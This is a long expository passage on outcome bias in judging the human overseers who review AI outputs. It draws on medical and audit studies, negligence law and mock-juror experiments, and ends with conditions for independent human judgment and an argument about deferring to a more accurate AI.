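We might expect professional evaluators to do better, since they know how often good decisions end badly. A long-running American Society of Anesthesiologists project studies insurance claims to determine what went wrong and whether substandard care contributed. Because the project depends on reviewers' opinions, the investigators tested the reviewers for bias, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

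Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. According to a US government summary of the study, the reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard if the injury was severe. Although every patient was harmed, the reviewers still treated the degree of harm as a sign of the quality of care.

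Recent work has found the same tendency in people who train doctors. van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave 62 supervisors in Rotterdam six written cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers on antibiotics in one version and deteriorates because of a clot in the other. The trainee's reasoning, including its flaw, is the same in both. On the Dutch ten-point scale, which has a pass mark of 6, supervisors gave an average of 6.26 when the patient recovered and a failing 5.25 when the patient did not.

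About 97% of the points in the supervisors' written comments concerned process. After a bad outcome they made 31% more critical points, and nearly all of these were also about process. Knowing the result led them to find more fault with the reasoning. An earlier experiment that van Sassen and colleagues describe found that physicians identified twice as many errors in the same diagnostic process if the diagnosis proved wrong. Asking evaluators to write about process, even on a form with no box for the outcome, will therefore not stop the outcome from influencing their evaluation.

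Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, looked at investigations of hospital accidents. Their 212 participants were members of the public, healthcare staff and patient safety experts. Each read about three incidents and the findings of an investigation, and the researchers varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. Average ratings of staff responsibility for the same incident rose only from 2.99 to 3.25 on a five-point scale between the mildest outcome and death, and ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not rise.

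Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. The experts assigned less responsibility overall, but their choice of punitive recommendations changed with the outcome about as much as the public's. Among the experts, 15% chose at least one punitive recommendation after little or no harm and 24% did after a death, compared with 25% and 34% of the public. With only 41 experts, this comparison depends on a handful of people, but it suggests that people can be lenient in general and still be influenced by outcomes.

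All of these studies used written cases. *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes* (Ferguson, 2025) instead compared coaches' real ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. A team that barely wins has usually played about as well as one that barely loses, so a sharp difference in ratings is hard to justify by the players' performance. Coaches lowered their ratings sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. Evidently, even evaluators who run a real team and have good reason to assess its players correctly overreact to a result that a single kick could have reversed.

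### Checks that find nothing

In the medical studies, the bad outcome is an injury, but auditors face a different kind. An auditor who notices something odd in a company's accounts may spend extra time investigating it, which costs money and can annoy the client. Usually the explanation is innocent, which raises the question of whether the extra work was a mistake.

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested audit supervisors for outcome bias. They held the junior auditor's suspicions and actions constant and appropriate, and varied whether the investigation uncovered a misstatement. Supervisors gave lower evaluations to auditors who found none. Consulting superiors during the investigation improved junior auditors' evaluations but did not effectively reduce the penalty for finding nothing. The International Federation of Accountants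 notes that the effect appeared even when the evaluators had approved the extra checking themselves. Auditors in the field expect this penalty, which gives them a reason not to investigate anomalies.

This finding matters more for overseers of AI than the medical findings do, because almost all careful checks of a reliable system find nothing. None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to its overseers is an inference. In the running example of 1,000 outputs, the careful reviewer catches 14 of the 20 errors and wrongly rejects about 20 correct outputs. If each rejection is a query that holds up the work while somebody looks into it, nearly six in ten queries turn out to be unnecessary.

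The same reviewer looks worse when the AI improves. If only 2 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer catches one or two errors and still raises about 20 unnecessary queries, so about 93% of the queries find no error. A supervisor who behaves like those in the audit experiments would see someone who keeps interrupting the work for no reason, even though the reviewer is working exactly as before.

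The rubber-stamper escapes nearly all of this criticism by raising almost no queries. If the supervisor counts both visible failures and fruitless queries as black marks, the careful reviewer gets more than 20 with the original AI and the rubber-stamper gets about two. The careful reviewer also gets credit for 14 catches, which may be enough to compensate. With the better AI, the careful reviewer gets hardly any credit because there are so few errors to catch.

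### When the outcome is fair evidence

It can still be rational to treat a bad result as a clue when the process is hidden. Baron and Hershey use the term "actor information" for knowledge that only the decision-maker has. They accept that a space-shuttle accident is a fair reason to suspect bad decisions if we know nothing else. They returned to the question in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1992). Accounting researchers often use the more neutral term "outcome effect", and *The outcome effect* (2013), a review, considers how far the effect is an undesirable bias.

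A law review essay, *Hindsight Evidence*, proposes a useful test. An outcome is evidence to the extent that one side's account of the facts makes it more likely than the other side's account does. Suppose an employer picks one faulty output at random and finds that the overseer approved it. In the running example, the rubber-stamper approves 95% of faulty outputs and the careful reviewer 30%. If the employer began by thinking the two equally likely, the probability that the overseer is a rubber-stamper becomes

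0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%.

This is a sound inference, not a bias. But suppose the employer hears about the error from a patient, and it is the only failure to surface in 1,000 outputs. As the earlier calculations showed, that pattern is slightly more likely with a careful reviewer than with a careless one. The same missed error can therefore be good evidence of carelessness or no evidence of it, depending on how the employer learned of the error.

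People can also give a bad outcome too little weight. *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes* compares people's judgments of auditor negligence with the probabilities that their own beliefs imply under Bayes' rule. People overestimated negligence when the implied probability was low and underestimated it when the probability was high. The paper calls the underestimation reverse outcome bias. Training evaluators to discount bad results would make these underestimates worse.

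The objection does not apply to Baron and Hershey's gambles, because the result of a fair roulette wheel is not evidence about the person who bets on it. It also does not apply to their fourth experiment, provided that subjects believed the statement that the physician had no further information. The card experiment is the most convincing, because the legitimate inference from the first card should have pushed ratings in the opposite direction. The replication stated the risk of death but did not rule out private knowledge as firmly.

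The studies of professionals are more realistic, but they isolate outcome bias less well because the outcome can be evidence about the quality of the decision. An anaesthetist who reads a short case summary may suspect that a permanent injury reflects some lapse that the summary omits. The Rotterdam supervisors knew what the trainee had failed to consider, but they had to judge how strongly the symptoms pointed to a clot, and learning that the patient had one is some evidence about that.

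The philosopher Hedden has developed this last point into a defence of hindsight bias. Even people who have all the original evidence can't be certain that they have weighed it correctly, so learning that something happened gives them reason to think the evidence pointed to it more strongly than they had supposed. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* replies that psychologists often recognise this and that the evidence for both biases is still ample. Hedden's argument is strongest when the evidence is vague, as in a difficult diagnosis, and has no force when the experimenter states that the risk is 8%.

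The objection is therefore strongest for overseers whose employers keep poor records. An employer who knows only that an overseer clicked "approve" has little besides results to judge by. Similarly, in Ferguson's football study, coaches' evaluations showed more outcome bias when they drew on less complete objective measures of performance. Better evidence about the process would give employers less legitimate reason to rely on results, and perhaps less temptation to rely on them too much.

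### Remedies

Telling people to ignore the outcome is the easiest remedy to try, but it has mostly failed. Van Sassen and colleagues describe such warnings as ineffective, and Kamin and Rachlinski's attempt to counter hindsight made no significant difference. Asking for more reflection did not help in Rotterdam either, where supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their comments and the gap between scores for good and bad outcomes stayed the same. An instruction that explains why the outcome is irrelevant may work better than a bare warning.

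Explaining why a fruitless check took extra hours did not help either. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, suspected that supervisors were penalising auditors for going over budget, so they had the audit budget file attribute the extra hours to appropriate scepticism. They reproduced the original penalty in three separate studies and could not reduce it.

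Rewarding auditors for appropriate checks that find nothing can make them less sceptical on later tasks that contain warning signs, according to a summary of three experiments in a university news release (Shipman, 2021). The auditors took the reward as an unexpected gain, and people tend to avoid risk when they feel they are ahead. However, a later release from NC State cites research suggesting that supervisors who reward appropriate scepticism, whether or not it finds a problem, develop staff who are more likely to detect and report signs of fraud. The results may differ because a single surprise bonus affects auditors differently from a supervisor's consistent practice.

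Changing the evaluator's point of view looks more promising. *A Matter of Perspective* reports an experiment in which taking the auditor's perspective improved performance evaluations. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Sezer and others, in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias. Both methods direct the evaluator's attention to what the decision-maker was trying to do at the time.

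Choosing evaluators who have no stake in the result may also help. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* examined ratings of reviews of scientific papers. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their paper, while other evaluators' ratings showed no strong trend of this kind. A team that wants its AI's outputs approved quickly has a similar stake, so it should probably not rate the overseer.

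Hiding the outcome is the most direct remedy, because evaluators cannot be influenced by a result they do not know and cannot guess. Peer reviewers, for example, tend to prefer studies with positive results. In one experiment that Aiyer and colleagues describe, reviewers were more likely to recommend publishing a fabricated manuscript if it reported a positive result than if an otherwise identical version did not. Some journals therefore offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods before the results exist.

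The argument for blinding evaluators to outcomes is stronger than the evidence that it improves the evaluation of people. Lea and colleagues list blinding among the methods that researchers should develop and test for accident investigations. Van Sassen and colleagues think that withholding outcomes altogether is neither feasible nor desirable in everyday medical training, partly because they think supervisors give more specific feedback about process when they know the outcome. Their data support that reason only weakly. Supervisors made more critical comments after bad outcomes, and critical comments tended to be specific, but the proportion of specific comments did not depend significantly on the outcome.

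Their practical objection is stronger, because a supervisor who works beside a trainee will usually find out what happened to the patient. An employer who evaluates overseers of AI can often avoid this problem by having someone assess a sample of reviews before the results are in, or by removing the results from older files. The sample has to include cases that ended well, because an evaluator who receives only files that led to complaints will guess that they ended badly.

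Blinding also prevents the evaluator from learning anything relevant from the outcome. Lea and colleagues mention unmasking alongside blinding, and an employer could use one after the other. The evaluator would record a rating of the review before learning the result, then explain any change made afterward. The evaluator would have good reason to lower the rating if a patient's illness led them to discover that the overseer had ignored a warning in the file, but should not change it just because the patient fell ill.

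## The legal standard of care

If a patient in Utah sues the physician who approved a harmful renewal, the court will have to judge the physician's review already knowing that it ended badly. Courts have decided negligence cases like this for well over a century, using rules that combine process and results. They decide whether the physician was careless by looking at what the physician did, but the physician has to pay only if the carelessness hurt somebody.

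### Duty, breach, causation and harm

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a negligence claim generally requires in American law: a duty, a breach, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. A physician has a duty of care to the patient whose prescription they review. They breach it if they fall below the standard of care, which is the care the law expects of a reasonable person or professional in the circumstances. For factual causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. The legal connection depends mostly on whether this kind of injury was foreseeable, and damages require an actual loss to the patient.

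The careful physician whose patient fell ill from an undisclosed herbal remedy did not breach the duty of care, and so is not liable. The careless physician whose patient stayed well breached the duty, but the patient has no loss to claim for. Only the careless physician who missed a side effect mentioned in the file is liable. Now suppose another physician approves a renewal without opening the file, and the patient falls ill from a herbal remedy that the file doesn't mention. This physician was careless and the patient was harmed, but the claim fails on causation because reading the file would not have prevented the illness.

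The result also determines how much a careless physician owes. If two physicians skip the same check and one patient gets a rash while the other loses a kidney, the damages will be very different. This makes sense if the purpose is to compensate patients, but it makes lawsuits a poor way to find careless overseers. In the running example of 1,000 outputs, the rubber-stamper misses 19 errors, so at most 19 of the 1,000 careless reviews could lead to a successful claim.

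Causation can also protect careless overseers. A patient has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. If careful reviewers catch 70% of errors, the patient can argue that a proper review would probably have caught this one. But if the errors are subtle and careful reviewers catch only 40%, the physician can reply that a proper review would probably have missed it too. On those figures alone, someone who never reads a file would escape liability for every error. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that courts are reluctant to decide individual cases on population figures. Much would therefore depend on the particular file, and a warning on its first page would help the patient a great deal. Some American states also allow patients to recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome.

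### The reasonable person and the Hand formula

Courts judge breach by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonably competent person would have done. The test is objective, so being new to a job is generally no excuse, though a defendant who knows more than most people has to use that knowledge. Courts compare professionals with an ordinary skilled member of their profession. English judges consider how likely and how serious the harm was, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and how useful the defendant's activity was.

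The American judge Learned Hand expressed part of this reasoning as a formula. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, considered a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Let B be the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

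B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was busy with wartime traffic and barges were likely to break loose.

To apply the formula to one extra check of an AI output, suppose the Utah physician has read a file and could spend two more minutes comparing it with the pharmacy's records. At $150 an hour, the physician's time costs $5. The check also needlessly delays one renewal in 100, and each delay costs $100, which adds an average of $1 per check. B is therefore $6.

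The check prevents harm only if the AI's output is wrong (2% of cases), the physician's first reading missed the error (30% of those), the pharmacy records reveal it (50%) and the error would have hurt the patient (5%). Multiplying these gives a P of 0.00015. If the average loss is $50,000, P × L is $7.50. That is more than $6, so skipping the check is negligent. All these numbers are invented, and the answer changes with them:

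| AI error rate | Average loss | Expected harm prevented | Cost of check | Is it negligent to skip the check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $50,000 | $7.50 | $6 | Yes |
| 0.2% | $50,000 | $0.75 | $6 | No |
| 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $15 | $6 | Yes |

The second row is awkward for oversight because the formula requires less checking as the AI improves, just as attention becomes more expensive for the employer. Less checking may be right for minor, reversible mistakes, but the third row shows that a very reliable AI can still need close checking if its rare errors are disastrous.

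Judges rarely do this arithmetic. Berz describes the formula as a way of thinking about risk, not as part of English negligence doctrine, and argues that it fails when nobody can estimate the inputs. A physician may know an AI's average error rate but not how often it errs for patients like the one whose file they are reviewing.

### Custom as a defence

Defendants often argue that they followed the common practice in their line of work, which judges treat as good but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. *The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932) concerned two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither crew heard the weather warnings. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios, but Hand still upheld the finding that the tugs were unseaworthy, because an adequate radio was cheap and a whole trade can be too slow to adopt new devices.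 He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Courts have traditionally given custom more weight in medicine, where judges and jurors are less able to assess the work themselves. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) note in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that American courts have usually compared physicians with what other physicians normally do, though courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would do.

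The leading English case is Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). A patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital used neither relaxant drugs nor restraints to control the convulsions. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions, and the hospital won. Under the Bolam test, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper.

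Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis. In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits of the practice. A judge can therefore reject a practice that its defenders cannot justify, however many doctors follow it. The case concerned a child who died after doctors failed to insert a breathing tube, and the court accepted the expert opinion that supported the defence.

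Berz sees good reasons for using both tests. Custom makes decisions more predictable and protects doctors from judges who know little about medicine. If custom were the only test, though, a doctor who tried something better would risk liability while colleagues who kept to outdated methods would be safe.

### When the accident speaks for itself

To prove breach, the patient has to show what the reviewer did wrong. A bad result alone is not enough, since even the careful reviewer in the running example misses some errors.

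Lawyers call the main exception res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In Scott v London and St Katherine Docks (1865), bags of sugar fell from a warehouse onto a man passing below. He could not show what the dock workers had done wrong, but such accidents don't usually happen when workers are careful. If the defendant controlled whatever caused an accident of this kind, the court can infer carelessness unless the defendant offers an explanation.

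Berz doubts that this will often help people injured by AI errors. Even well-tested systems make mistakes, and several companies and professionals may share control of them. As the running example showed, a single missed error discovered through a patient's complaint is also almost no evidence of carelessness.

Some errors are much stronger evidence that nobody checked the AI's work. A brief that cites a court case invented by an AI suggests this, because anyone who looked up the case would fail to find it. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a 2026 ruling in which a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute. The lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings and had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. This was a sanction, not a negligence ruling,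 so the other side did not have to prove each element of negligence.

Missing records can also count against a defendant. In Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co (2010), the court looked more favourably on an employee's evidence because the employer had failed to carry out noise assessments that the law required. But in Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan (2012), the court refused to count a missing call log against the defendant when nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz argues that the same reasoning should apply to AI. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, so deleting them early could damage an organisation's defence. Berz adds that clinicians should also record how they weighed the AI's advice, which the system's logs may not show.

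### Directors, trustees and auditors

Some other areas of law and regulation, such as the law on company directors, come closer to judging process alone. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision was in the company's interests. Unless a shareholder rebuts this presumption, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise, even if it lost the company a lot of money.

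In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves before agreeing to sell the company. They had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. The court found them negligent even though the decision appeared to have turned out well, with a sale price nearly 50% above the market price. Results still mattered to the damages, which depended on whether the shares had been worth more than the sale price. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

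The directors resemble overseers because they approved a proposal that someone else had prepared. But courts are lenient with directors partly because shareholders want them to take business risks, and this reason does not apply to someone whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes.

The law is stricter for trustees who invest other people's money. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most American states have adopted, requires courts to judge a trustee's decision by the circumstances at the time, not by hindsight, and to consider each investment as part of the whole portfolio. A trustee who diversifies sensibly is not liable just because the market falls. Putting everything into a single speculative share is probably a breach of duty even if the share doubles. The beneficiaries would then have no loss to recover, but they may be able to have the trustee removed.

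Inspections of auditors are the closest comparison. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors select completed audits and read the working papers, in which the auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions. These papers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work. The inspectors can report a deficiency if the auditors gave an opinion without enough evidence, even if the company's accounts were correct. An employer could inspect an overseer's reviews in the same way.

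### What courts expect from someone checking an AI

Experts say there are few established precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in fields such as radiology (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Most malpractice claims settle out of court, and those that go to trial can take years. Statutes that define human review may eventually set a clearer standard for some overseers.

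Berz argues that, for now, English courts should apply the usual professional standard. If a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which publishes clinical guidance, has endorsed an AI tool, a doctor who relies on it is ordinarily acting reasonably. But the doctor must use the tool for its intended purpose and consider other evidence about the patient. Suppose an AI fails to flag a brain tumour and the doctor orders no further tests. The doctor may have a good defence if the patient's symptoms and test results were consistent with the AI's finding, but relying on the AI may be negligent if they plainly contradicted it.

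The American Medical Association wants more protection than this. Bettelheim reports that the association called in November 2026 for legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a shield would protect careful physicians from juries swayed by a terrible injury, but unless it depended on a proper review, it would also protect those who rubber-stamp the AI's output.

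### How mock jurors judge people who disagree with AI

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have studied mock jurors. Tobia and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults for an experiment in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read about a physician treating ovarian cancer with advice from an AI system. The system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

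Legal scholars had warned that physicians would increase their liability by following unusual AI advice. The participants did prefer the standard dose, but they cared more about whether the physician had followed the AI.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany, using data from 2023. The table groups both sets of average ratings by the dose the patient received.

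| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, a physician who gave the same dose with the same result scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had disagreed. By 2023, the gap among Americans was 0.42. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the penalty for overruling the AI was only about a third as large.

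They also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall but also gave their lowest rating (5.31) to a colleague who overruled the AI to give the high dose.

In both experiments, participants knew that the patient had been harmed. When the physician had overruled the AI, participants could easily conclude that the AI's advice would have been better, which the physician could not have known. Hindsight may therefore explain some of the penalty.

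Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University studied how an AI's findings affect people's judgments of radiologists who miss something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 73% when the AI had flagged it. In the cancer case, almost 79% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the abnormality.

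It can be rational for jurors to count the AI's flag against the radiologist, because a flag is a warning and a careful radiologist should look again. How much the warning means depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. Berz gives the example of a mammogram test that detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy patients. If 1% of patients have cancer, only about 9% of those flagged have it. A radiologist who dismisses a flag from such a test will usually be right, but the patients who sue are the ones whose flags were correct.

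Jurors seem to understand this when told. They were less likely to side against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rates. For example, when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third.

A 2026 follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives more direct evidence about process. Its 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. Depending on the version, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, but 74.7% of participants sided with the patient after a single reading and 52.9% after two.

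Jurors who already know about a terrible injury can therefore still give credit for a better process, but the radiologist who read the scan twice still lost more often than not. The participants read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time, and that each practice must decide whether the legal protection is worth the extra time.

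Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame when an AI system is involved. Of their 199 participants, 36% assigned some fault to the AI. When participants learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, they often shifted its share to the victim or the person using the AI. This happened in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. The users in these scenarios were not employed as overseers, but an overseer could plausibly be blamed in the same way.

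### What if everyone rubber-stamps?

Suppose every physician who reviews renewals approves them without reading the files. A physician who is sued could cite Bolam and call colleagues to testify that this is normal practice.

The defence is weaker than it looks, because the colleagues would have to admit in court that they do not do the reviews they sign for. Under Bolitho, they would also have to show that somebody had weighed the risks and benefits of not reading the file, and being in a hurry would not be enough. The T.J. Hooper also supports the patient, since opening a file is an easy precaution, as carrying a radio was.

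The Hand formula supports the patient less clearly, because the result depends on the AI's error rate. Suppose a proper review takes three minutes and costs $7.50, plus about $2 for the correct renewals it delays. It catches 70% of errors, while rubber-stamping catches 5%. With the 2% error rate and $50,000 loss used earlier, the review prevents $32.50 of expected harm, so rubber-stamping is clearly negligent. If the AI errs in only 0.2% of cases, the review prevents $3.25 of expected harm and costs almost three times as much.

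A profession in that position could reasonably argue for abolishing the review or checking only a sample. Pretending to review every file would be much harder to defend, because patients and regulators may be relying on the physician's approval, as in the first phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot. The pretence also hides evidence of whether the review is worth keeping.

### What if the AI is better than the professional?

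Some legal scholars expect malpractice law to require doctors to use AI once it is demonstrably better than they are. If they are right, a doctor who overrules the AI could look careless even after thinking hard about the case.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the physician is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 18.5% of cases. The physician is right and the AI wrong in 4.25% of all cases (0.85 × 0.05), so when they disagree, the physician is right only about 23% of the time. A physician who always overruled the AI in these cases would make many more mistakes than one who always deferred to it.

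That does not make every decision to overrule the AI careless. The 23% is an average, and it no longer applies if the physician knows something the AI does not, such as that the patient started a new medicine yesterday. Berz similarly argues that the AI's average performance may not hold for a particular doctor and patient. The physician also often has options besides choosing between the two opinions. If a second test is cheap, ordering one whenever the physician and the AI disagree could catch many of the AI's errors without relying on the physician's judgment alone.

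Berz would therefore not hold a doctor liable merely for rejecting the advice of a more accurate machine. A doctor could have a duty to follow the advice only if the tool was lawful and suitable for the patient, an authoritative body had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it made its recommendation. Even then, the doctor could reject the advice for a good reason, though vague unease would not be enough. This is a sensible way to judge process, but it is hard on experienced doctors who often have correct hunches they cannot explain.

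The experiments with mock jurors suggest that physicians have a legal incentive to agree with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing is too risky for radiologists, because their disagreement will be used against them if they are wrong. They can protect themselves by ordering more scans whenever the AI flags something, even if they think it is mistaken. Patients then go through unnecessary tests, and the radiologist's judgment has less effect on their care.

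## What independent judgment requires

When a physician agrees with an AI, the approval looks the same whether they studied the patient's file or only wanted to avoid a lawsuit. An overseer exercises independent judgment when they reach a conclusion by weighing the evidence and would have reached a different one if the evidence had been different. Several laws on automated decisions rely on a similar idea, because they apply differently when a person has really made the decision.

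### Five conditions

An overseer needs access to the underlying evidence. The Utah physician needs to see the patient's answers and medication history, not just the AI's recommendation or summary of the file. An AI that overlooks a side effect when assessing a file will probably leave it out of the summary too, so a physician who reads only the summary can't catch the mistake.

The overseer also needs to understand both the subject and the system's weaknesses. A person who can't tell a dangerous drug interaction from a harmless one could read every page and learn nothing useful. A physician who doesn't know that the AI ignores herbal remedies will not think to ask about them.

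Independent judgment also requires enough time for the case. A prescription renewal for a healthy patient on one common drug might need 30 seconds, and one for a patient on nine drugs might need 20 minutes.

An overseer can form a judgment without having the authority to decide otherwise. A nurse with no power to stop a prescription, for example, can still conclude that it is dangerous. But that judgment protects the patient only if someone with authority acts on it.

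An employer can supply all of this and still get no independent judgment, because the overseer's decision also has to depend on the evidence. If a physician reads a file and approves the renewal, but would have done the same had the file mentioned fainting spells, the physician has not exercised independent judgment.

Independent judgment also requires that the overseer's decision would have been different if the evidence had changed and the AI's recommendation had stayed the same. The recommendation must stay the same because even a physician who copies every recommendation may decide differently when the evidence changes. If the file had mentioned fainting spells, the AI might have recommended against renewal, and this physician would then have withheld the drug, but only because the recommendation changed.

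The change in the evidence also has to be realistic. Almost anybody would object if the AI renewed a prescription for a patient recorded as dead. Independent judgment depends on whether the overseer would notice the kinds of error they are there to catch, and this is a matter of degree.

One way to measure it uses only cases where the AI recommends approval. Let a be the probability that the overseer rejects the output when it is wrong, and b the probability that they reject it when it is correct. The overseer's responsiveness to the evidence is then

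a − b.

Statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. In the running example of 1,000 outputs, the careful reviewer catches 70% of errors and rejects 2% of correct outputs, for a score of 0.68. The rubber-stamper catches 5% of errors and rejects no correct outputs, for a score of 0.05. A score of zero means the overseer is as likely to reject a correct output as a wrong one.

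### Agreeing with the AI and seeing its answer

An independent reviewer will usually agree with an AI that is usually right, so a single approval is only weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The careful reviewer approves about 966 of the 1,000 outputs and the rubber-stamper approves 999. An employer who initially thinks the two equally likely and then sees one approval should raise the probability of a rubber-stamper from 50% to about 51%.

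An overseer can judge independently even after seeing the AI's output. People often check calculations when they already know what the answer is supposed to be. Keeping the output from the overseer also doesn't guarantee independent judgment, since the overseer may guess or copy a colleague.

Seeing the AI's answer first makes independent judgment harder. In the mammogram experiment, the same radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong than when it was correct, even though they had the images in front of them. Some employers therefore ask reviewers to record a judgment before they see the AI's answer.

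The AI's recommendation is also evidence, so a reviewer who ignores it discards information. A physician can weigh an AI's warning alongside the patient's history and still judge independently, but not if she relies on the warning instead of the history.

### Four reviewers

In a hypothetical case, four physicians each review the same 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of which are wrong. The first studies every file and usually agrees with the AI. The second is an expert who sees the answer at a glance. The third has proved less accurate than the AI and so approves everything. The fourth rejects one output in 20 at random to look diligent.

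In the table, the physician who studies the files has the same rates as the careful reviewer in the running example. The expert's rates are invented.

| Physician | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Responsiveness | Mistakes in 1,000 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Studies every file | 70% | 2% | 0.68 | 26 |
| Expert at a glance | 60% | 1% | 0.59 | 18 |
| Always defers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 20 |
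| Rejects at random | 5% | 5% | 0 | 68 |

The physician who studies every file judges independently despite agreeing with the AI about 97% of the time. An expert who decides quickly also judges independently if the evidence still determines the answer. An experienced physician may recognise a dangerous combination of drugs as quickly as most people recognise a misspelt word.

The expert's claim still needs testing, because an observer cannot tell an expert's glance from an inattentive one. The expert may not be able to tell either, since seeing a recommendation on the screen can make that answer seem obvious. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong, so seniority alone does not show that the claim is true.

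The physician who rejects outputs at random fails completely. They reject about 50, and only one of those rejections catches an error. The physician who studies the files rejects 34, so an employer who counted disagreements would think the first physician was more independent.

The physician who always defers is the hard case because they make fewer mistakes than the physician who studies every file. As with the rubber-stamper, careful review still does better if missing an error is much worse than wrongly rejecting a correct output.

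### Deferring to a more accurate system

The case for deference is serious. We defer to doctors, pilots and electricians because they are more likely to be right than we are, and few people think this irrational. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that we should accept an authority when following it makes us more likely to do what we already have reason to do, and that its instructions should then replace our own weighing of those reasons. If we sometimes overruled the authority on our own judgment, we would lose part of the benefit.

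The same argument seems to work for an accurate AI. In the earlier example, the AI was right 95% of the time and the physician 85%, and their errors were independent, so the physician was right in only about 23% of their disagreements. On this view, a physician who approves whatever the AI recommends has drawn a sensible conclusion from its track record and isn't being lazy.

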